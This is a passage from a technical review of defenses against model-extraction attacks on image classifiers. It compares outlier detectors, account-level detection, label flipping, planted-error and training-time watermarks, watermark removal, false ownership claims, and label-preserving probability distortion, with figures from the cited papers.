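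The owner could add unusual images to the test set and choose a threshold that doesn't flag them as suspicious. This protects customers who send such images but lets more attack queries through.

### How often detectors flag unusual honest inputs

Mei and colleagues measured this tradeoff for the simple confidence detector, using models without outlier training. To represent honest customers with unusual inputs, they sent smaller, noisier handwritten digits from the USPS collection to the digit classifier, and photographs of the same kinds of objects from the STL-10 collection to the CIFAR-10 classifier. For each classifier, they set the threshold so that 95% of honest queries passed, then counted how many attack queries also passed.

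| Classifier | Honest queries | Attack queries | Attack queries that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | MNIST test images | Clothing | 5.3% |
| MNIST digits | USPS digits | Clothing | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | CIFAR-100 images | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 images | 57.8% |

An owner who wants to spare customers with USPS-style digits has to let through more than half of the attack queries instead of one in twenty. At the stricter threshold, the detector flags more than 5% of the USPS digits, but these figures don't show how many more.

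The harm to a customer with unusual inputs depends on how unusual those inputs are. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports how well several detectors distinguish shifted images from typical ones. It uses AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random shifted image as more unusual than a random typical one, so 50% is no better than guessing. For two image collections close to the training data, most detectors scored between 54% and 59%. For stronger shifts, three detectors that measure distances between internal features scored between 85% and 87%.

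These scores translate into rough flag rates if both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 5% of typical inputs would then flag 7% to 9% of mildly shifted inputs and 43% to 48% of strongly shifted ones. So a customer with a slightly different camera would hardly notice the defense, but one with very different images could get wrong answers almost half the time.

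Image quality has a similar effect. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that differences in style and quality give some legitimate images scores closer to those of outliers. In tests on heavily corrupted images in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of legitimate images also accepted 85% of images from outside the model's classes, averaged over 15 kinds of corruption. At that threshold, a targeted defense would miss most of an attack.

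*USAD* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for detectors that judge a batch of images together. The detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of batches from CIFAR-10.1, a mildly shifted version of CIFAR-10, and caught every batch of attack images. But those attack images were adversarial examples, which differ statistically from the substitute photographs that copiers often send.

The same problem can affect groups of people. If a group is rare in the training data, its members' inputs may look like outliers for that reason alone. *FairOD* (2020), a paper on fair outlier detection, defines a group's flag rate as the share of its members that a detector flags. An owner can compare this rate across groups. Papers on targeted defenses generally report only average accuracy on standard image collections.

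### Judging accounts instead of single queries

Some honest queries differ more from the training data than some attack queries do, so no threshold on single queries can separate the two groups perfectly. Mei and colleagues therefore built a defense, D-ADD, that evaluates each account's recent queries together, so one unusual photograph matters little if the rest look normal.

D-ADD works with features, the numbers a network computes from an image just before it chooses a class. For each class, the owner records the mean and covariance of the training images' features, which describe where they are centered and how they spread out. The service also keeps a window of each account's latest queries. When a new query arrives, it groups the window by predicted class and computes a distance for each class:

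‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr[Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)].

Here μ₁ and Σ₁ are the mean and covariance for the training images, and μ₂ and Σ₂ are those for the account's queries. The first term measures how far apart the means are, and the second measures how much the covariances differ. The service averages the distances, weighting each class by its share of the window. If the average exceeds a threshold, the service returns a random label.

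A random label is equally likely to be any class, so repeating a query reveals nothing, however many times the attacker asks.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, extended the method with an adjustment for customers whose images are all shifted in the same way. It moves each query's features partway toward the centers of the classes the model considers likely. An honest but shifted image usually has one likely class and moves toward its center, while an image unlike any class barely moves. The extended version gave these results against a data-free attack that sees only labels:

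| Task | Service, no defense | Service with D-ADD | Clone, no defense | Clone with D-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 99.25% | 98.97% | 97.95% | 12.72% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 90.51% | 90.51% | 73.78% | 10.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.27% | 94.27% | 89.01% | 10.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.53% | 74.16% | 68.71% | 2.85% |
| Flowers-17 | 88.75% | 88.75% | 67.05% | 5.61% |

Most of these clones perform close to random guessing, and honest users lost at most 0.37 points. The original version, with larger windows, did slightly better, with a worst loss of 0.09 points. These are the strongest results for targeting on a label-only service.

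However, the service accuracies were measured on test images, and Mei and colleagues themselves call it "overly idealized" to assume that customers send such images. They also tested the detector on shifted images, using a threshold that passed 95% of honest queries. The extended version let through 2.0% of attack queries when the honest customers sent USPS digits and 5.7% when they sent STL-10 photographs, while the single-query confidence detector let through more than half in both cases. D-ADD also worked when customers asked about only three of the ten classes. But Mei and colleagues didn't report the accuracy these customers would receive at the threshold used for the main results, so how much accuracy they would lose is unknown.

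Judging accounts also changes which customers get wrong answers. Under Adaptive Misinformation, a customer with some odd images gets wrong answers for those images. Under D-ADD, a customer whose window crosses the threshold gets random labels even for ordinary images, until the window looks normal again. On CIFAR-10, accuracy for that customer falls from 94% to 10%. If 1% of customers were always over the threshold, average accuracy would drop by only 0.84 points. An average loss of 0.1 points could mean that one customer in about 840 was getting only random labels. That customer could at least discover the problem by repeating a query, because D-ADD draws a new random label each time.

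The service fills each new window with training images, which gives new customers some protection from wrong answers but also protects new attackers for their first few queries. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) notes that most deployed defenses analyze one account at a time, which attackers with many accounts can exploit.

### Flipping one label in sixteen

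A milder penalty would limit the damage when the detector flags an honest customer. *A Comprehensive Defense Framework Against Model Extraction Attacks* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense called AMAO that gives flagged accounts mostly correct answers.

AMAO also starts from the model's confidence, but it first softens the probabilities so that overconfident answers to attack queries stand out less. An account's suspicion score is the share of its queries that the detector has flagged. Once the score is too high, the service divides the account's queries into groups of 16 and changes one label per group to the class with the lowest predicted probability.

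The best label to flip is one the model predicts with very high confidence, since that error harms the clone most. But queries arrive one at a time, and the service can't change an earlier answer. AMAO therefore uses an optimal stopping rule. It answers roughly the first third of each group correctly, then flips the label of the first query whose gap between the highest and lowest class probabilities exceeds every earlier gap. If no such query comes, it flips the label of the last one. The service also records each image whose label it flipped and gives near-copies the same wrong label, so an attacker can't expose the error by sending slight variations. The flipped labels can later help identify a stolen copy.

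A customer flagged by mistake loses about six points of accuracy, compared with 84 under D-ADD on CIFAR-10. The attacker also gets 15 correct labels out of 16. If the flips were random, an attacker copying a ten-class model would need only about 15% more labels to compensate. Jiang and colleagues choose their flips to do more damage than random ones. They also use adversarial training, which teaches the model to resist adversarial examples and makes it harder for an attacker to create informative queries near the decision boundary. In their label-only tests, clones were less accurate than under a rival defense that also altered labels.

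Adversarial training affects every customer, including those the detector doesn't flag. Jiang and colleagues report a total loss of benign accuracy below 3%. They attribute it to this training because they expect the wrong labels to reach almost no honest users. They, too, took their honest queries from the standard test sets.

A suspicion score can make an unusual customer almost certain to be penalized, even if the detector flags only a moderate share of their queries. Jiang and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.1 in one example. If the detector flags 5% of a typical customer's queries, the score has about a 4% chance of exceeding 0.1 after 50 queries, and almost none after 500. A customer whose inputs trigger the detector 15% of the time will almost certainly be above the cutoff after 500 queries. A longer history makes the score more reliable, but the score measures how unusual a customer's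 inputs are, so an honest customer with an unusual camera cannot lower it.

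## Planting wrong answers that identify a stolen copy

An owner can let the copying succeed and prepare to prove it afterward. The service gives every customer a very small number of wrong answers and keeps a record of them. Researchers call this set of planted errors a watermark. A clone trained on a customer's answers learns the errors too. If a rival's model repeats a hundred peculiar mistakes from one customer's record, it almost certainly came from that customer's queries.

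The main advantage of planting wrong answers is that about a hundred are enough to prove theft, however many queries the attacker sends. Random flips, by contrast, slow an attacker only if they spoil a large share of the data. Neither method requires the owner to recognize hostile queries. A thief who wants to sell a competing service has to open it to the public, and then the owner can test it. In the 2025 talk *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, Asokan judges current attempts to prevent or detect copying ineffective and recommends deterrence instead.

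### How DAWN plants its errors and finds them again

*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first system that plants such errors at the query interface. The system needs no change to the model. For each query, it combines the input with a secret key and computes a hash, a 256-bit number that looks random but is always the same for the same input and key. If the first half of the hash falls within, say, the lowest 0.1% of possible values, the customer gets a wrong answer. The second half determines how DAWN shuffles the model's highest class probabilities, and the class that ends up with the highest probability becomes the answer. The wrong label therefore tends to be one to which the model gave a relatively high probability, which makes it equally hard for attackers and honest customers to spot.

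DAWN gives the same wrong answer each time a planted input is sent, so repeating a query doesn't expose the error, but sending slightly altered copies might. To prevent this, DAWN can use a mapping function that reduces each input to a coarse summary before hashing, so that near-copies share one hash. In a test on handwritten digits, 85% to 93% of slightly altered copies of planted inputs kept both the model's prediction and the same summary. However, Szyller and colleagues left the mapping function out of their main experiments, and Asokan, who helped design DAWN, says suitable ones are difficult to find.

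The attacker then trains a clone on all the answers, and a large enough network memorizes the planted errors as isolated exceptions.

To make a later claim credible, the owner publishes hashes of the model and of each customer's list of planted errors on a public, timestamped board. The hashes reveal nothing, but they prevent the owner from changing the lists afterward. When a suspicious service appears, a trusted judge checks the owner's list against the published hash and confirms that the owner's model gives answers different from the planted ones. The judge then sends the listed inputs to the suspect. In the main experiments, the claim succeeds if the suspect returns the planted label for more than half of the inputs. The accused can refute the claim by showing that they registered their own model first.

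### How many errors a proof takes

An innocent model will match some planted labels by accident. Szyller and colleagues assume that with m classes it matches each one with probability 1/m. The probability that it matches at least k out of n is then

P = Σ C(n, j) × (1/m)^j × (1 − 1/m)^(n − j), summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. With ten classes and 109 planted errors, an innocent model would match about 11. The chance that it matches 55 or more is about 2 in 10²⁶.

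The owner needs odds this extreme because the judge may have to test every customer's list. Szyller and colleagues aim for a total risk of a false match below 2⁻⁶⁴. With a million customers, the risk for each list must be a million times smaller, or 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶, which requires 109 errors. By the same formula, a service with one customer would need about 80, so serving a million customers adds fewer than 30 errors to each list. Models with more classes need fewer errors because accidental matches are rarer. A model with 43 classes needs 47 errors, and one with 256 needs 27.

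The label-change rate is the number of planted errors divided by the number of queries an attacker needs for a usable clone. With 109 planted errors and 100,000 queries, the rate is 0.109%. (*DAWN* inverts this ratio in its text, but its table of rates is correct.) At this rate, a service that answers 10 million queries a day would alter about 10,900 of its daily answers. If the model is 94.7% accurate, about 10,300 of those would replace correct answers.

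Even this few wrong answers are too many for some services. Chakraborty, Xing and colleagues (2022) argue in *DynaMarks* that deliberately false predictions can be unacceptable in malware detection or cancer diagnosis. Even with an average loss of only 0.1 points, a patient could receive one of the planted wrong diagnoses.

The owner also has to guess how many queries the attacker will need. If 0.109% of answers are planted errors, the 5,000 answers used to train a clone would include only five or six. An innocent ten-class model would match all five errors on a list with probability 1 in 100,000, so about ten in a million such lists would match it by accident. Planting 109 errors in 5,000 answers would require a rate of 2.2%, and honest users would lose about two percentage points of accuracy. The 100-query attack on graph neural networks described earlier couldn't collect 109 errors even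 if every answer were wrong.

### Results on six models

Szyller and colleagues set the rate for six image classifiers and copied each one. They used PRADA, a label-only attack that creates more queries by altering a few genuine images, on the three smaller models, and KnockoffNets, with 100,000 general photographs and the full probabilities, on the three larger ones.

| Target | Label-change rate | Clone, no defense | Clone with DAWN | Planted errors reproduced |
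|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), small | 0.426% | 95% | 78.93% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, small | 0.184% | 61.00% | 61.43% | 98.23% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 0.068% | 60.03% | 60.95% | 71.17% |
| Traffic signs, large | 0.047% | 97.43% | 97.72% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 0.109% | 88.27% | 88.41% | 100% |
| Caltech objects, large | 0.027% | 72.74% | 71.98% | 93.54% |

All six clones reproduced well over half of their planted errors, so the judge would have identified each of them. (The figure for the large traffic-sign clone is listed as 72.5% instead of 100% in the watermark removal tests, but that would still be enough to identify it.) Honest users lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on every service.

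DAWN had almost no effect on the accuracy of five of the clones, and four of those were slightly more accurate with it than without. This agrees with the theory of random flips, under which flipping 0.109% of the labels on a ten-class service raises the number an attacker needs by about 0.2%. The owner gives up some accuracy to be able to identify a stolen copy, but this hardly slows the theft.

The digit clone is an exception, losing 16 points. Szyller and colleagues don't explain why, but that small network was fragile in other tests too. When they trained it directly on digits with 250 planted errors, it reached 97% accuracy with ordinary training but at most 53% with dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. The loss appeared in only one of six cases, so an owner shouldn't count on it.

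### Attackers with many accounts

DAWN keeps one list per customer, and each list has to be long enough to serve as proof on its own. If an attacker splits the queries evenly over several accounts, each list shrinks in proportion. To keep the same confidence, the owner must multiply the label-change rate by the number of accounts.

Szyller and colleagues expect at most a few tens of colluding accounts, though some real campaigns have used many. The Caltech model needs only 27 errors, so the rate of wrong answers required for 35 accounts is still below 1%. The CIFAR-10 model would need a rate of 3.8% for 35 accounts and 10.9% for 100, and the higher rate would lower accuracy for honest users by about ten percentage points. With roughly 900 accounts, each would send the CIFAR-10 model only about 109 queries, and every answer would have to be wrong.

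The increase isn't necessary if the owner can tell which accounts belong together and combine their lists. DAWN gives the same answer to an input no matter who sends it, so the clone contains all the planted errors regardless of how many accounts collected them. But the owner has to group the accounts using other evidence, such as payment details or internet addresses, because trying groupings until one matches the suspected copy would greatly increase the risk of an accidental match.

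### Removing the planted errors

An attacker can remove the planted errors by copying the clone. The clone has memorized them as exceptions for particular inputs and answers all other inputs normally, so the attacker can send it new inputs and train a second clone on the answers. This takes more data but no additional queries to the owner's service.

When Szyller and colleagues tried this on the large CIFAR-10 clone with another 100,000 photographs, the second clone reproduced only 11.9% of the planted errors, about what chance would produce with ten classes. Its accuracy was 84.9%, down from 88.4% for the first clone. For the other two large models, the second clone lost one point or less. They conclude that DAWN cannot protect a model from an attacker with unlimited natural data. Still, a thief who has to train a second CIFAR-10 clone to remove the planted errors loses 3.6 points of accuracy,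 while honest users lose only about 0.1.

Attackers with little data did much worse. Their first clones were already poor, and the second copy of the small traffic-sign model fell from 50.7% to 29.5%. Szyller and colleagues suggest medical imaging as a field where data are scarce enough for the watermark to survive, but Chakraborty and colleagues consider false answers unacceptable in that field.

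Pruning, which deletes some of the clone's connections, was less useful to the thief because it usually ruined the clone before it removed the errors. On the large traffic-sign clone, however, deleting half the connections cut the share of reproduced errors from 72.5% to 33.3%, below the judge's threshold, and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. An innocent model would match only about 2% of the errors by chance with 43 classes, far less than 33.3%, so a judge with a lower threshold could still have identified the copy.

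A thief can also try to recognize the judge's test queries, since the thief once sent those same inputs. Adding noise to the queries defeats an exact lookup. Szyller and colleagues found that comparing one query with 100,000 stored photographs took about seven seconds, but they compared the photographs one by one, and an indexed search would be much faster.

Planted wrong answers don't help against a thief who keeps the clone private. A company that uses the clone internally, or an attacker who uses it to practice attacks on the original, never exposes it to a judge. Szyller and colleagues exclude this case from the start.

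### Paying in training instead of in altered answers

An owner can also put the watermark into the model itself. Owners usually add a trigger, such as a small white square, to some training images and teach the model to give those images a chosen wrong label. Customers almost never send images with the trigger, so the service doesn't have to falsify any ordinary answer.

The simple version doesn't survive copying. In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) found that a network tends to use different neurons to recognize the trigger than to do the real task. An attacker who sends only ordinary images therefore copies the behavior of the task neurons but not the response to the trigger.

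The solution adds a term to the training objective that rewards the model for representing triggered images and ordinary images of the target class in the same way. The two tasks then share neurons, so copying one also copies part of the other. In six tests, the clones gave the chosen label to between 19% and 66% of triggered images, after subtracting the rate for unmarked models. With the simple version, the figure was at most 9%. The owner could claim ownership of a clone with 95% confidence using fewer than 100 queries, a much weaker standard of proof than DAWN's.

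Training-time watermarks generally reduce accuracy for honest users more than DAWN does. Jia and colleagues report an average loss of 0.81 points compared with the simple watermark. Most losses were between 0.1 and 0.6 points, but a deeper network for clothing images lost 3.3. *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 compared with a model without a watermark, and losses of about 8 and 20 points for two other training-time watermarks. *ComMark* (2025) reports losses of 0.6 to 1.7 points for a newer design.

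In return, the owner gets a mark that doesn't depend on the number of accounts or the length of the attack. It also identifies a copy made by stealing the model file directly, which DAWN's errors can't do because they exist only in the served answers. But the mark is the same for every customer, so it can't reveal which one made the copy.

### Later tests of both kinds of watermark

In *Neural Honeytrace*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2025) retested DAWN and entangled watermarks against attackers who adapt to a defense. One of these attackers sends several altered versions of each image and averages the answers. The table gives the share of planted errors or triggered images for which a CIFAR-10 clone returned the owner's chosen label.

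| Attack on CIFAR-10 | DAWN: mark reproduced | DAWN: clone accuracy | Entangled: mark reproduced | Entangled: clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 49.1% | 85.4% | 39.9% | 88.7% |
| Labels only | 49.4% | 81.1% | 8.9% | 82.8% |
| Averaging over altered copies | 6.5% | 85.1% | 2.1% | 87.5% |

DAWN's mark is just as strong when the attacker sees only labels. The 49% figure probably understates its strength. Xu and colleagues assumed that half of all queries came from attackers, so the clone may have seen only about half of the recorded errors and reproduced nearly all of those. DAWN's separate lists for each customer would avoid counting errors the clone never saw.

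The entangled watermark almost disappears when a copy is trained on labels alone, and on CIFAR-100 it disappears completely. Xu and colleagues explain that the copy learns such marks from the probabilities. An ordinary image that slightly resembles a triggered one gets a slightly higher probability for the target class, and a hard label usually hides this difference. Results vary widely. Xiao and colleagues, using different attacks, found over 99% of the mark in their CIFAR-10 copies.

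Averaging nearly erased DAWN's mark and lowered the clone's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Xu and colleagues describe the flips in their version of DAWN as random, so the attack might work less well against a version whose mapping function gives near-copies of an input the same wrong label. The attacker also has to send more queries.

Neural Honeytrace, a watermarking scheme, flips a label with a probability that rises with the query's similarity to a secret set of triggers. In all ten CIFAR-10 attacks in the Neural Honeytrace paper, the clone reproduced at least 36.6% of the watermark. On a task with 200 bird species, the scheme's served answers were about two points less accurate than those of the watermarks added during training, and clones trained only on labels were 13 to 14 points less accurate. On CIFAR-10, clones trained only on labels were about as accurate as under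 the other schemes.

Methods for removing watermarks after copying have also improved. *SoK* (2021) reported combined attacks that removed every watermark in its survey. Xiao and colleagues designed an attack for entangled watermarks. The thief strongly distorts a few genuine images, gives them random labels, and retrains the model on these and ordinary images. This moves the decision boundary in the regions where triggers are likely to lie. On a watermarked CIFAR-10 model, the attack reduced the trigger's success rate by 91 points and accuracy by only 0.54 points.

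Xiao and colleagues then built a watermark to resist this attack. They trained the model to put varied, unrelated images into a single class, so no boundary separates an ordinary image from the same image with the trigger added. The watermark lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, and it still appeared on 75% to 79% of the test images after copying and attempted removal. *T2S* (2026) simulates the theft during training and adjusts the watermark until the simulated copy retains it.

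### When the accuser is dishonest

The odds of 2⁻⁶⁴ apply only to accidental matches. A dishonest owner could choose the evidence so that it matches an innocent competitor.

The crudest way to make a false claim of theft is to inspect a competitor's model and then pick evidence that matches it. *MeMark* (2026), which proposes a watermark for spiking neural networks, found that a claimant could use this method to raise the match in the model's outputs from 16 of 32 bits, the level expected by chance, to all 32. Timestamps prevent this, because the claimant would have to register the evidence before the other model appeared. They also help when a thief adds a second watermark to a stolen model to confuse the judge. That tactic rarely worked in *DeepTracer*'s (2025) tests, where the thief's mark survived on at most 11% of test inputs and the owner's on at least 95%.

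*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), from a team that included two of DAWN's designers, describes a way to make false accusations that timestamps don't stop. It relies on adversarial examples, which often fool several models trained on similar data. Against DAWN, the dishonest owner uses the secret key to compute a wrong label for each of some ordinary inputs. The owner then alters each input slightly until their own model gives that label, and registers the results as planted errors. Models built later will tend to make the same mistakes, so the list can incriminate a competitor who copied nothing.

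The judge could recompute the wrong labels from the altered inputs, but DAWN's mapping function is built to ignore small alterations. In the experiments, more than 88% of the altered inputs passed this check, and the accuser could drop the others. The judge could also check that the accuser's own model doesn't make the planted mistakes, but the accuser can pass this check by retraining the model on the altered inputs with their correct labels.

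Liu and colleagues tested five ownership schemes, including DAWN and entangled watermarks, and report that false claims succeeded against all of them in realistic settings. One of the falsely claimed models was behind Amazon's Rekognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) found the same weakness in methods that identify a model by its existing behavior, without a watermark, again using a simple method for generating adversarial examples.

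Asokan lists three remedies, each with a drawback. The judge could generate all watermarks, which would create a bottleneck. The judge could instead verify that owners generated them correctly, which is expensive. Developers could train their models to resist transferable adversarial examples, but this would lower accuracy, so customers of innocent companies would also get more wrong answers. For DAWN, the judge would need proof that a customer sent the listed inputs, since the false claim depends on the owner making them up.

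## Leaving the label unchanged, and what deliberate flips add

Random flips, targeted misinformation and planted errors all give some honest customers a wrong label. An owner can prevent this by never changing the top label. The service may still distort the probabilities it returns, as long as the model's predicted class stays ranked first.

If the defense distorts the probabilities but leaves the label unchanged, customers who read only the label lose nothing, whatever they send. This includes customers with unusual inputs, whose losses under other defenses can be hidden by a small average. The defense needs no detector, so the owner doesn't have to guess how much honest traffic looks unusual. It also suits services such as cancer diagnosis, where even a handful of deliberate errors may be unacceptable. It can badly damage a clone if the attacker trains on the distorted probabilities.

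### How ADS-C keeps the label

Ullah and Khojasteh built their defense, ADS-C, on a method for language models that Savani, Trockman and colleagues introduced in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). The original method adjusts the probabilities from which a language model picks its next word, so that its text is poor training material for anyone trying to copy the model. ADS-C makes a similar adjustment to a classifier's class probabilities.

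The owner first has to find out which distortions would harm a clone. The attacker's clone is out of reach, so the owner trains a small stand-in, the proxy, and works out which small change to its parameters would make it agree less with the target. The owner then makes two copies of the proxy. One has its parameters shifted slightly in the harmful direction, and the other has them shifted equally far in the opposite direction. For each query, the service computes a value for every class y:

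d(y) = [log w(y) − log b(y)] / 2ε.

Here w(y) and b(y) are the probabilities that the worse and better copies give to class y, and ε sets the size of the shift. A positive value means that a clone would get worse if it gave class y a slightly higher probability. The service multiplies each value by a strength s, adds the result to the target's log-probability for that class, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

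Without a further safeguard, this is the defense that fell below break-even in the first section. It changes the probabilities by about the same amount whether the top two classes are far apart or nearly tied, so it flips the near-ties first. These flips harm customers more than they harm an attacker who uses the probabilities. A customer who reads the label gets a wrong answer as soon as the second class overtakes the first, while the clone's training data hardly change because the two probabilities are still almost equal. At a strength of 0.5 on CIFAR-100, the flips caused all 12.2 points of the benign accuracy loss but only 3.1 of the 5.9 points that the clone lost.

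ADS-C therefore calculates a separate limit on the strength for each input. Let gap(j) be the difference between the log-probabilities of the top class and a rival class j, and let push(j) = d(j) − d(top) be the rate at which the distortion closes that gap. The limit is

s(x) = the smallest value of [gap(j) − m] / push(j),

taken over all rivals with a positive push. The reserve m, which Ullah and Khojasteh set at 0.05, is the lead that the top class must keep. The service uses the limit or the strength the owner asked for, whichever is lower, and leaves the answer alone if the limit is negative.

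Suppose the top class leads its closest rival by 5.5, which makes it about 245 times as probable, and the push is 17.4. (These are the CIFAR-100 medians for the lead and the largest push.) A strength of 0.5 would shift the gap by 8.7, and the rival would become the top class. The strength is therefore limited to (5.5 − 0.05) / 17.4 = 0.313, which closes the gap by 5.45 and leaves the top class ahead by 0.05, or about 5% in relative probability. This example assumes that the closest rival also gets the largest push. Usually the class with the largest push starts much further behind, and the median CIFAR-100 image keeps its label up to a strength of 0.91.

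The distortion can't change the label. After it is applied, the top class leads rival j by gap(j) − s × push(j). The limit keeps this lead at m or more for every rival that started at least m behind. If any rival started closer, the strength is zero and nothing changes. Rescaling shifts all the log-probabilities equally, so it can't alter their order. The proof doesn't depend on where the input came from, so it covers a blurred photograph from an unfamiliar camera as well as a typical one. In 360 test runs, Ullah and Khojasteh found no change in the service's accuracy beyond computer rounding error.

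These tests used the attacker from the first section, who had the target's own training images. The table gives results at a strength of 3, the highest Ullah and Khojasteh tried in the main comparison.

| | Service, with or without ADS-C | Soft-label clone, no defense | Soft-label clone, ADS-C | Hard-label clone, with or without ADS-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 71.2% | 47.3% | 30.0% | 47.0% |
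| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.4% | 51.8% | 81.6% |

Clones trained on soft labels lost 17.4 points on CIFAR-100, 29.6 on CIFAR-10, and 13.3 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. To do as much damage without the limit, the owner would have had to give up 22 to 33 points of the service's accuracy.

The defense did not hurt an attacker who trained on the hard labels. Ullah and Khojasteh compared the labels for all 50,000 queries on both CIFAR tasks and found no difference between the defended and undefended services. The distorted probabilities are now much worse for training than the labels returned with them, so a sensible attacker will discard the probabilities and, on these confident targets, lose almost nothing by doing so.

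The defense still harms customers who use the probabilities. In the worked example, a prediction that was 245 times as probable as its rival looks like a near-tie once ADS-C has altered it. A hospital that sends uncertain cases to a specialist would send far too many. Ullah and Khojasteh argue that the honest customer of a classifier reads the label. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, take the opposite view that withholding probabilities harms customers and outside scrutiny. This dispute doesn't arise on a label-only service, because its customers never see a probability.

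### The hard-label floor

Any defense that never changes the top label shares ADS-C's weakness against hard-label attacks. An attacker can discard everything but the label and have exactly the data that an undefended label-only service would have provided. Such a defense therefore can't reduce the accuracy of the attacker's best clone below that of the best clone trained on labels alone.

A label-only service returns no probabilities that the owner could distort, so a rule of never changing the label leaves its output undefended. Honest users and the attacker both receive the classifier's original labels.

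Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, stated this limit early and designed their defense around it. They aimed only to force attackers to fall back on labels. They distorted the probabilities with a function that maps two different true values to the same served value, which makes the distortion hard to reverse. On CIFAR-10, three attacks that tried to use the distorted probabilities produced clones that agreed with the target on 10% to 22% of inputs, while a clone trained on labels agreed on 78%. Reaching 78% took 4,800 queries with undistorted probabilities and 19,200 with labels alone. The defense therefore quadrupled the number of queries an attacker needed, but a service that returns only labels has the same effect.

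In *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*, Wu, Fu and colleagues multiplied the classifier's output probabilities by a fixed table that mixes the classes. They designed the table to keep the predicted label, but they report results where benign accuracy dropped by one, two and five percentage points, so it does change some labels. With a one-point drop, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 clone fell from 85.2% to 61.8%. The attacker trained that clone on the mixed probabilities, so the result doesn't apply to a service that returns only labels.

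*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) provides a separate check on the floor. Its defense replaces the probabilities for a query with those of an earlier, similar query that had the same top label. This guaranteed an unchanged label before ADS-C, which Ullah and Khojasteh call the first defense of its kind for classifiers with no cost in accuracy. The paper tested its defense and several rivals against attacks that used 50,000 images from other collections. When the target was trained on the 256 object categories of Caltech256, a clone trained on labels scored 72.47% under every label-preserving defense, the same as with no defense. The scores were just as uniform on the other three tasks.

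| Task | Target | Clone from probabilities | Clone from labels | Clone from labels averaged over altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 objects | 85.7% | 83.0% | 72.5% | 75.8% |
| 200 bird species | 82.2% | 71.3% | 49.1% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 66.0% | 55.5% | 61.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 87.3% | 83.5% | 86.2% |

Here the probabilities helped the attacker much more than in Ullah and Khojasteh's tests, adding as much as 22 points on the birds. This is probably because the attacker sent unfamiliar images to targets trained with outlier exposure, so the answers were less confident and carried more information beyond the top class. In this situation, an owner who stops serving probabilities gains real protection without giving anyone a wrong label.

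The last column shows that attackers can recover some of it. They use the same idea as the averaging attack on DAWN, sending several shifted, turned or stretched copies of each image and averaging the labels. If seven of ten copies come back as "sparrow" and three as "finch", the attacker has a rough soft label made from hard ones. On CIFAR-10 this recovered most of the difference between labels and probabilities, but it took several queries per image.

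The averaging attack also makes *ModelGuard*'s results look slightly too good. The best clone that Tang and colleagues trained against their defense reached 59.7% on CIFAR-100, below the 61.2% in the table. But the defense doesn't change the label of any altered copy, so an attacker who ignored its probabilities and averaged the labels would get the 61.2% clone.

The owner can lower a clone's accuracy below this floor only by changing some labels. The question is then how much accuracy honest users lose for each point the clone loses.

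### What deliberate flips bought

Ullah and Khojasteh measured this by relaxing their guarantee. They kept the limit for most inputs but lifted it for a randomly chosen share, which received the full strength of 3. At that strength, most inputs without a limit get a wrong label. Whether the limit is lifted depends on the input and stays the same from query to query, so this is fixed noise.

They then trained one clone on the soft labels and another on the hard labels. Even when some labels were wrong, the hard-label clone still did better at every setting, so a well-informed attacker would choose it. The exchange rate, meaning points of clone accuracy removed per point of benign accuracy lost, therefore has to be calculated using the hard-label clone.

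When the limit was lifted for 10% of inputs, honest users of the CIFAR-100 service lost 6.4 points. The hard-label clone lost 8.5 points, falling from 47.0% to 38.5%. The clone's loss was therefore 1.33 times the users' loss. Ullah and Khojasteh report 1.35, presumably from unrounded figures.

| Inputs without the limit | CIFAR-100: benign accuracy loss | CIFAR-100: exchange rate | CIFAR-10: benign accuracy loss | CIFAR-10: exchange rate |
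|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4 points | 1.35 | 7.9 points | 1.07 |
| 30% | about 19 points | 1.02 | about 23 points | 1.02 |
| 50% | about 32 points | 0.89 | about 39 points | 0.99 |
| 70% | about 45 points | 0.81 | about 54 points | 0.97 |

(The approximate losses follow from Ullah and Khojasteh's formula, which multiplies the share of inputs without the limit by the loss when no input has one. That loss is 64.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 77.6 on CIFAR-10.)

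The best of these settings improves the owner's position a little. On CIFAR-100, the flips widened the service's accuracy lead over the clone from 24.2 points to 26.3, but the service lost 6.4 points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the lead grew from 11.1 points to 11.7, and the service lost 7.9. If the defended clones varied between runs as much as the undefended ones did, the error would be roughly 0.1 on the CIFAR-100 rate of 1.35 and 0.05 on the CIFAR-10 rate of 1.07. The CIFAR-100 result would then be a real gain, while the CIFAR-10 result would be hard to distinguish from break-even.

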